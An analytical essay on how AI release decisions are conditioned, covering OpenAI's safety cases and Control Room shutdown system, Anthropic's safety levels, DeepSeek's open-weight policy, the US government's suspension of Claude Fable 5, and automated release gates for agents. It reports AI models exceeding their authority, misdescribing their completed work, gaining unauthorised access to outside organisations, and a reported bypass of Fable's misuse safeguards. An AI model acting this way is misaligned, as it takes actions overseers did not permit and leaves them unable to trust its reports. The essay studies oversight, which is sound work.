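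OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. In September it called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubted whether they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). It seems unlikely that OpenAI reached the rigour of the nuclear industry in six weeks, so "safety case" in the November rule probably means something less rigorous.

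A central system called Control Room enforces these conditions. It checks whether each research job has permission to continue and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. A researcher can't ignore such a condition, just as a pilot couldn't ignore the F-35's combat ban. But Control Room can confirm only that an approved safety case exists, so people still have to judge whether its argument is sound.

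On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that its gates can stop a model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users accurately what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on laziness, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Presumably a model that gives up less easily is also more likely to bypass limits that its user set deliberately.

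OpenAI rejected a finished model outright despite fierce competition, and it deserves some credit for that. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would reject a model customers would love, because a model that oversteps its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a bad product. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face incident, when another model that exceeded its authority could have been very damaging.

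It is also hard for outsiders to tell what standard a model must meet. Jain's statement gave no score or pass mark. The framework's thresholds cover a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on its behavior. OpenAI had written in August that it needed an approach beyond the framework. Until it publishes one with stated criteria, outsiders have to take its word that the next model is better.

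In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. They can publish what they find, which should make it harder for OpenAI to interpret its rules in its own favour, but this doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

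### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under level 2. A model needed level 3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

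Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied level 3 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger through testing, as it had for every earlier model. It ruled out the need for level 4. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under level 2.

This decision reversed the usual burden of proof. Anthropic's rule requires safeguards when tests are inconclusive, whereas a rule that requires them only once the company has shown that a model is dangerous would allow a release without them. A company also has less to gain from weak testing under Anthropic's rule, because an inconclusive result no longer saves it the work of adding safeguards. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex nine months later, and again when it first suspected that Astra might be Critical.

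The precaution caused fairly little disruption. Level 3 added protection against theft of the model, and filters that block a narrow range of questions and answers about such weapons. Most users would never notice the filters, though some legitimate biologists would. Anthropic said that acting early would also let it improve the safeguards through experience. The choice would have been much harder if the required safeguards had not existed, because the company would have had to hold back a product based only on a suspicion.

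Shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Critics objected, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that this weakened the standard just as it was about to apply. Anthropic recorded the change openly in its policy, and no company can easily defend itself against a skilled employee who already has access. But changing a requirement days before the deadline gives people reason to suspect that the company would otherwise have missed it, as was the case with the F-35, whose requirement the Pentagon lowered when Lockheed could not meet the original.

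Anthropic made a bigger change to the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It relies more on regular public risk reports and on publicly announced, nonbinding safety goals. Critics saw the change as the loss of Anthropic's most important promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, replied that pausing would help nobody if competitors carried on.

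Kaplan's argument, which is also behind OpenAI's clause on competitors, has some merit because a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in the lead. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and that harm nearly always comes from competitors. A company that makes an exception for competition has therefore given up most of the promise.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This is a precondition for release, and it costs Anthropic sales. The word "general" leaves room for limited releases to selected users. Anthropic decides for itself when the filters are good enough, so the pause will be easier to judge if the company publishes the test the filters had to pass.

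Outside assessors rate Anthropic above its competitors, though not always by much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and placed it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. A good grade does not rule out failures, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

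### DeepSeek's conditions for a download

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it. DeepSeek became popular partly by giving its models' weights away. It released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use and modification.

Critics thought that DeepSeek released its models carelessly. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that the company did not appear to have tested its v3.2 model for safety before release. In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The problem was common in China. Nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only 3.6%, or about 31, of the 857 models they had released in recent years, according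 to a SemiAnalysis count cited in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on a Bulgarian news site.

DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control. The company will assign each model one of three levels for each risk. Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the levels.

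| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open models | The standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the best open models, but behind the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with a release in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

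The safety margin is the distance between the risk that remains after safeguards and the level the company considers unacceptable. If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin for an L3 model, it may delay the weights, release a different version or remove some abilities. Accounts differ on how firm this policy is. The Bulgarian article quotes a passage saying that DeepSeek *may* withhold the weights in such a case, while Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* reports that it will not publish a model whose risks it finds too high.

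DeepSeek decides separately whether to release a model's weights and whether to offer the model through its own website and programming interface, so approval for one does not cover the other. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company writes that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and seldom whether to release it. It also plans to switch off its online service's protections when testing models for possible download, because the weights don't include those protections.

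This separation is the best part of the policy. It works like the partial approvals that OHRP allows research ethics boards to give, and it makes people less likely to assume that an "approved" model is approved for every use.

A weakness of the levels is that they compare a model with its competitors and don't directly measure how dangerous it is. If another company releases the weights of a model that can attack hospitals, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 and need only the standard checks. A model at L3 today could also fall to L2 next year because closed models have improved, even if its own capabilities stay the same.

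One argument for DeepSeek's rule is that a model weaker than one already available gives an attacker little that is new. OpenAI accepts similar reasoning in its clause on competitors, but it promised to announce any change it makes under that clause and to stay stricter than the competitor. DeepSeek's levels adjust automatically. If every company that releases weights followed DeepSeek's rule, each could release a slightly more capable model than the last company did after an internal review, and these small increases could add up to a large one.

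DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing, according to the Bulgarian article. It would record the safety margin internally, so outsiders may never see the evidence. The policy is only days old, and DeepSeek has not named a model that it would withhold. Its sincerity can't be tested until the first L3 model.

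### When nobody can take a model back

All three kinds of condition work for a model that stays on its developer's servers. If the developer makes the weights public, only preconditions work well, because they apply before release, while the developer has the only copies.

An operating limit works only if somebody can refuse service. OpenAI can block an account that asks for help with attacks, but DeepSeek can't block, or even see, a copy of its model running on someone else's hardware. A licence could forbid misuse, but it won't deter a criminal who is willing to break into a hospital. Safety training built into the weights helps against careless users, but a skilled user can try to remove or bypass it as often as they like without anyone noticing.

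A post-release obligation has a similar problem when the weights are public, because nobody can withdraw them from use the way a regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft. The developer can keep its promise to repair a flaw and publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, a study of the safeguards in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that once someone shares a working method of bypassing them, misuse can continue indefinitely.

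A simple calculation shows how much the ability to switch a model off is worth. Suppose a model would be useful for 24 months. It provides 1 unit of benefit a month if the developer hosts it and 2 units if anyone can download it, because more people can adapt it. With probability *p*, it has a hidden danger that does 10 units of harm a month. If so, the developer discovers the danger after one month and switches the hosted model off, but downloaded copies stay in use for the full 24 months.

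| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected result | Result at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | 24 | 1 − 10 = −9 | 24 − 33*p* | 17.4 |
| Release weights at once | 48 | 48 − 240 = −192 | 48 − 240*p* | 0 |
| Host for six months, then release weights if safe | 6 + 36 = 42 | −9 | 42 − 51*p* | 31.8 |

Hosting the model is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is below about 73%. Releasing the weights immediately is worthwhile only if that chance is below 20%, even though open weights bring twice the benefit. The main argument for conditional approval is that a developer can act on much weaker evidence if it can correct its mistakes. Otherwise, it needs most of its evidence before release, so its decision has to be close to pass-or-fail.

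In this example, hosting the model first is usually best. Releasing the weights immediately is better only if the chance of danger is below about 3%. DeepSeek's policy allows hosting first because the company approves hosting and weight release separately. However, the example overstates the benefit of hosting first because it assumes that six months of hosted use would reveal the danger. Some dangers appear only after someone has retrained the model or removed its safeguards, which users of a hosted service can't do. Testers can find some of these dangers by turning off the service's protections, but they would also have to retrain the model as an attacker might.

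Hosted models are not fully reversible either. If a criminal uses one to find a flaw in a bank's software, the criminal will still know about the flaw after the company switches the model off. If a thief copies the weights, the company can no longer withdraw the model, just as if it had released the weights for download, but the public gets none of the benefits. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic include security against theft among their safeguards, and why the argument over insiders at Anthropic mattered.

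Supporters of open weights argue that the same models also protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, who calls the claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

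Whoever wins that race, open weights also let outside researchers examine the model and let companies use it on confidential data without sending the data to anyone. If DeepSeek withholds its strongest models, some customers will turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI, so one company's caution may reduce the danger only slightly. A shared rule would reduce it more, but in August 2026 the US government's voluntary reviews of advanced models reportedly covered only closed ones.

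## The US government's conditions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, off the market three days after its release. Two weeks later it had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. At the time, officials were still designing a programme of voluntary reviews under an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Both models were on general release by early July, but the government has not published the rules it now applies.

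### A release and a recall

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which AI companies could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials were mainly worried about models that can find unknown flaws in important software. In April, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first.

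On 9 June, before the framework existed, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards beforehand with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private firms. US authorities reportedly raised no objection when the company announced the release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

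At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, wherever they lived. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had formally imposed an operating limit, but it had the effect of a total ban because Anthropic could not apply it.

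The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

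A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark quoted by the Atlantic Council, that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, and the director of the CIA compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it had worked closely with the government for weeks. Both accounts could be true if a long collaboration broke down on the last day, but nobody has published what officials asked for in those hours.

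### The terms of Fable's return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

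Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic described its promises in more detail, and the table roughly matches its descriptions to the commitments in the letter.

| Commitment in the letter | Anthropic's public description |
|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Investigate serious ways around the safeguards, tell the government, and share the repairs for independent testing |
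| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards |
| Report malicious activity | Notify officials of significant misuse, and show them threat reports before publication |

Anthropic also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help develop a voluntary industry standard. It wrote that it was already doing some of the listed work, so not everything in the table was a new concession.

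Anthropic is clearly responsible for meeting these obligations after release, and the consequence of breaking them is severe. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic could therefore keep every promise and still lose its permission, which makes the promises less valuable to it. The published accounts also give no deadlines and no test of what counts as proactive.

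The status of Mythos 5 was less clear. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that neither model required a licence any longer. Yet the Atlantic Council describes Mythos as still confined to approved US organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to widen access. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, was also available only to vetted partners in September. Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos before the government intervened, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the later restrictions was the company's own policy.

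### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and, according to Sam Altman, had planned an open launch. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to vet each customer. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to only about 20 companies, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

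The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) mentions no conditions on the wide release.

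A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

### Who could say yes

That was a correct reading of the executive order. But two weeks before OpenAI's preview, the government had shut down a competitor's model that officials had helped test. OpenAI might have been legally free to refuse the request, but it had good reason to fear that the government would shut down its model too.

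It was also unclear which officials OpenAI had to satisfy. The company had discussed a phased release with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. After it shared its plan with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. The executive order had assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models were covered, and the Treasury and two security agencies to design the framework. The order against Fable came from another body, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

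Nobody had settled what counted as approval. Anthropic released Fable after hearing no objection, but the lack of an objection did not protect the company. Axios described the participants in the GPT-5.6 preview as approved by the government, whereas OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government". The difference matters because a company that only has to share its list of customers can add one without waiting for an answer.

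The classified tests that would decide which models the framework covered were not due until August. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 fell below the "Critical" level in its own rules, but the government had not adopted them. The government and the companies also had not agreed on how serious a way around a model's safeguards had to be before the government should act. Anthropic began drafting a measure of this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each method on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

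When the White House denies that it gives permission for releases, it also leaves nobody clearly responsible for them. If criminals had used GPT-5.6 in a serious attack that July, the White House could have said the release was OpenAI's decision, and OpenAI could have pointed to weeks of government testing. A company that officials ask to wait also has no formal refusal to appeal.

### Seven pages that nobody outside can read

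Officials finished the framework by the start of August. On 4 August they briefed a handful of technology firms and told them it would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews they knew little about.

In September, OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and Altman called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

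The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The nonprofit had also asked for records that identify the framework's legal authority. As of early December, the public knows the framework's title, date and length, but not its tests or the criteria for passing them.

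The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy, since detailed tests of hacking ability could help an attacker. But it could keep the tests secret and still publish the thresholds. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has done this with export rules for decades. It published how strong encryption had to be before controls applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects to leaving the process to officials' discretion.

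In *The Many Open Questions*, which Lawfare published in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a company under review may also share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute that tested Fable, because its work depends on getting models early.

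Conner had set out the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner wrote that no single step created a licence, but that the government now decided which standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when everyone else could have it. The government could use a secret system of this kind to favour political allies or punish a company the president dislikes. Conner had no evidence that the GPT-5.6 review was used this way, and conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

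The suspicion had some basis in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company over limits on military uses of Claude. But critics other than the administration's opponents on the left also complained about licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

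The legal basis for the order against Fable is also in doubt. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questions whether export-control law applies to a model that stays on its developer's servers. A foreign user has only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the bureau has said potential access does not count as release. The Trump administration had cancelled a planned rule that would have put some models' weights on the control list. No court has reviewed the order because Anthropic complied and the government lifted it within weeks.

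### Did Anthropic keep its commitments?

There is little public evidence either way. Fable 5.1 went on general release on 1 September, so the government had evidently not reimposed the controls by then. That suggests officials were satisfied, or at least not dissatisfied enough to repeat the shutdown. Anthropic reported that month that it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The report is evidence that the company was looking for misuse, but it doesn't show whether officials saw the findings first, as Anthropic had promised.

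CAISI could in principle check such promises, but it is in a weak position to do so. According to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, it has since changed its name, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Without those reports, outsiders would not know whether it is checking Anthropic's work carefully. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

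Newer promises are easier to check. On 3 December the administration met six companies that had signed a separate AI accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. It also reports that they would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether an auditor has started work by the deadline, but not how much the auditor is allowed to see.

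### What the limits bought

The strongest argument for the shutdown is that a government can switch a hosted model back on after a false alarm but can't undo a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind stronger safeguards. When someone gets past those safeguards within days, officials can't immediately know whether a worse method will follow. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, credits the controls with keeping the models from foreign adversaries such as China.

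The shutdown probably prevented little harm from the reported technique. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If so, taking Fable offline barely limited attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but more than 100 cybersecurity specialists publicly supported its position. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. Officials could not have been sure on 12 June that the shutdown would prevent so little harm, but a few days of joint testing might have shown this.

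The shutdown led Anthropic to repair the model quickly and make more detailed promises of cooperation. But the repair made the model less useful to programmers, and Anthropic might have made the same repair without a shutdown if officials had sent it the report. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use Fable before the order. Security teams looking for flaws in their own systems were among those who lost access.

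The GPT-5.6 limit was much less burdensome. Nobody lost a tool they already relied on, the delay was under two weeks, and OpenAI could enforce a list of 20 companies far more easily than Anthropic could enforce a rule about nationality. The limit gave CAISI more time to test, but the results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra tests found anything that the previous month's tests had missed.

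At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned Trump and the heads of both companies that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI firms as well as their foreign customers. Those customers have Chinese alternatives. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Many Chinese models can also be downloaded, so an American order could not cut off access to them. It is too early to say how many customers have switched because they fear losing access, since Chinese models are also cheaper.

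The Atlantic Council warns that developers may tell government testers less if anything they disclose can lead to a shutdown. Outside researchers who find a minor weakness in a competitor's or partner's model could also become less willing to report it.

Both companies asked for a steadier process without rejecting government review. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. It asked for "a repeatable process" instead. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law that applies equally to every leading developer.

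Two proposals would settle some of what was unclear in June. The Atlantic Council wants the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model, and to send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. Under its proposal, an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The written finding would have forced the government to state its case against Fable, but the 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown.

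The other proposal is a bill that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced on 10 November. It would make reviews mandatory and give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A company would then know who decides, how long the decision can take and what happens if the deadline passes. It would still need to know whether the Commerce Department could use export controls to withdraw the model within days of its release.

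## Automated release gates for AI systems, with and without a middle verdict

The US government spent weeks testing GPT-5.6 before its general release. But a company that updates its customer-service agent several times a week needs a decision within hours, so it may leave most of that decision to a program. Such a program, called an automated release gate, runs a set of tests on each new version and issues a verdict based on the results. In 2026, researchers and software firms proposed several of these gates, mainly for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Most of the gates have a middle verdict, and their rules are precise enough to calculate how much someone learns from receiving it.

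### How the gates decide

The simplest rule uses a single pass rate. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a gate for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. It approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios and rejects one that passes fewer than 80%. An agent that scores in between is "conditional", which means an authorised person must review it before it goes into production.

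A single pass rate counts all failures equally. Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. If the trial were scored as a test, the agent would have a pass rate of about 93% and a "conditional" verdict. A dozen or so more easy customers would have raised the rate to 95%, enough for full approval, although the bank is legally liable for every missed match.

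A hard block deals with this problem. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) scores an agent out of 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and information, its compliance with the rules, and the organisation's control over it. The overall score is the geometric mean of these four scores, so one low score lowers it more than it would an ordinary average. An agent needs 85 to be "ready" and 65 to be "ready with caveats", but a prohibited use, a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence caps the total at 64. DfE's rule that one red point makes the whole result red works the same way. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the software.

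An agent may also do a task correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the gate has to allow for chance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that reasonably fit the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The range is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, it is still inconclusive after 100 runs but becomes a pass after 200.

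Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 200 runs of one scenario could cost $3,000. For routine updates, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs, with a method that can stop early. Under the interval rule, 30 runs would produce a pass at 85% only if every run succeeded. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would succeed in all 30 runs only about one time in five. Teams that can't afford many runs would therefore often get an "inconclusive" verdict, even for good agents.

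*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate in use at an IT consulting firm for systems that use a client's documents to answer questions. The gate estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old version's. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate in use on a marketing chatbot still in development, with targets for task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and source citation.

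| Gate | Pass | Middle verdict | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong Tuan and Sanyal | 95% of scenarios or more | 80% to just under 95%: an authorised person decides | Under 80% |
| Bousetouane | Score of 85 or more | 65 to just under 85: release with monitoring, restrictions or repairs | Under 65, or any hard block |
| Bhardwaj | Whole range at or above the required rate | Range includes values on both sides: a person decides | Whole range below the required rate |
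| Zeloni and colleagues | Probability of a worse version under 50% (40% in a stricter setting) | From there to just under 80%: manual review | 80% or more, or a critical failure |
| Maiorano | All five targets met | A narrow miss: engineers examine it | Any result below 70% of its target |

The definition of a narrow miss can be generous. Maiorano's safety target is 95%, and the threshold for a narrow miss is 70% of that, or 66.5%, so a version that fails a third of its safety tests is held for examination rather than rejected.

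### "We do not know yet" and "permitted, with obligations"

The middle verdicts in the table have two meanings. Bhardwaj uses "inconclusive" when the evidence doesn't settle whether the agent is good enough. The agent is not approved for use, and the sensible next step is usually to gather more evidence. "Ready with caveats" means that the agent may be used while somebody monitors, restricts or repairs it. This is a conditional approval, for which an owner and a deadline matter more than further testing.

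As in medical research, readers can't reliably tell from the word "conditional" which meaning applies. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's "conditional" verdict keeps the agent out of production until a person approves it, and imposes no obligations after that. An engineer who reads the verdict as permission could release an agent that nobody has approved.

Software settings can cause the same confusion. Bhardwaj's gate reports an inconclusive result to the release system as a code, which a team can configure as a warning instead of a failure. If the release system ignores warnings, the release goes ahead with no obligations, even though the result was inconclusive. Bhardwaj chose not to block these releases automatically, because teams may accept an uncertain result if a person oversees it, so the safeguard depends on someone reviewing the result.

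Zeloni and colleagues are stricter about missing evidence. Their gate has a fourth verdict, "not evaluable", for a version with no usable results. If only some results are missing, the version goes to manual review at best. If the AI model that grades the answers returns a malformed score, the gate records an error instead of counting the score as zero or rounding it to a valid one.

### Five tests, in numbers

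A small example shows how much one can learn from a near miss. Suppose a gate has five independent tests. A good model passes each test 90% of the time, and a flawed model 30% of the time. There are ten flawed candidates for every good one, as might happen when a team trains many versions and few turn out well.

A good model passes all five tests with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a flawed one with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. There are five ways to fail exactly one test, so the chance of passing exactly four is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 33%, for a good model and 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or 2.8%, for a flawed one. The table shows the rounded results of applying these rates to 100 good and 1,000 flawed models.

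| Tests passed | Good models | Flawed models | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59 | 2 | 96% |
| Exactly four | 33 | 28 | 54% |
| Three or fewer | 8 | 969 | Under 1% |

A gate that requires all five passes wrongly rejects 41% of the good models, but about 96% of the models it clears are good. A gate that requires only four clears 92% of the good models, but only about 75% of the models it clears are good. The false clearance rate also rises from 0.24% to about 3%, so out of a thousand flawed candidates, the gate clears about 30 instead of about 2.

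Only about 54% of the models that pass exactly four of the five tests are good, though a team might call them "conditional" and assume they are nearly as good as the models that pass all five. Under the costs in the worked example at the start, a 46% chance of a flaw would make a limited release worse than waiting, even if everyone obeyed the limit.

The middle verdict is much more useful here when it leads to more testing. Suppose the team gives the 61 models in the middle group three more independent tests and clears only those that pass all three. About 24 of the 33 good models pass, as does about one of the 28 flawed ones. Counting the models that passed at once, the gate now clears 83% of the good models, and about 96% of the cleared models are good. That is as reliable as requiring all five passes, and it clears more than half of the good models that the stricter rule would have rejected.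 Fewer than 6% of the candidates need the extra tests.

The right response also depends on the mix of good and flawed candidates. If there were only one flawed model for every good one, about 92% of the models with exactly four passes would be good, and releasing them with conditions might be reasonable. If a gate reports only the test results, the team can't tell from its report which case applies.

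### When tests err together

The example assumes that each test errs independently, but real tests often share a blind spot, so a flaw that gets past one safety test may also get past similar ones. If the same weak grader marks every test, passing more tests also adds less evidence than it seems to. Zeloni and colleagues checked two AI models that grade whether an answer is supported by its sources. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, the cheaper grader would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the better one about 78%. The cheaper grader's reports were well formed and its explanations plausible, so nothing in them revealed the problem.

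Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, works out how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of flawed models that the gate clears, *σ* the share of good models that it clears, and *Ω* the number of flawed candidates per good one. The share of cleared models that are good, which Pollanen calls precision, is

precision = 1 / (1 + *Ω* × *q*/*σ*).

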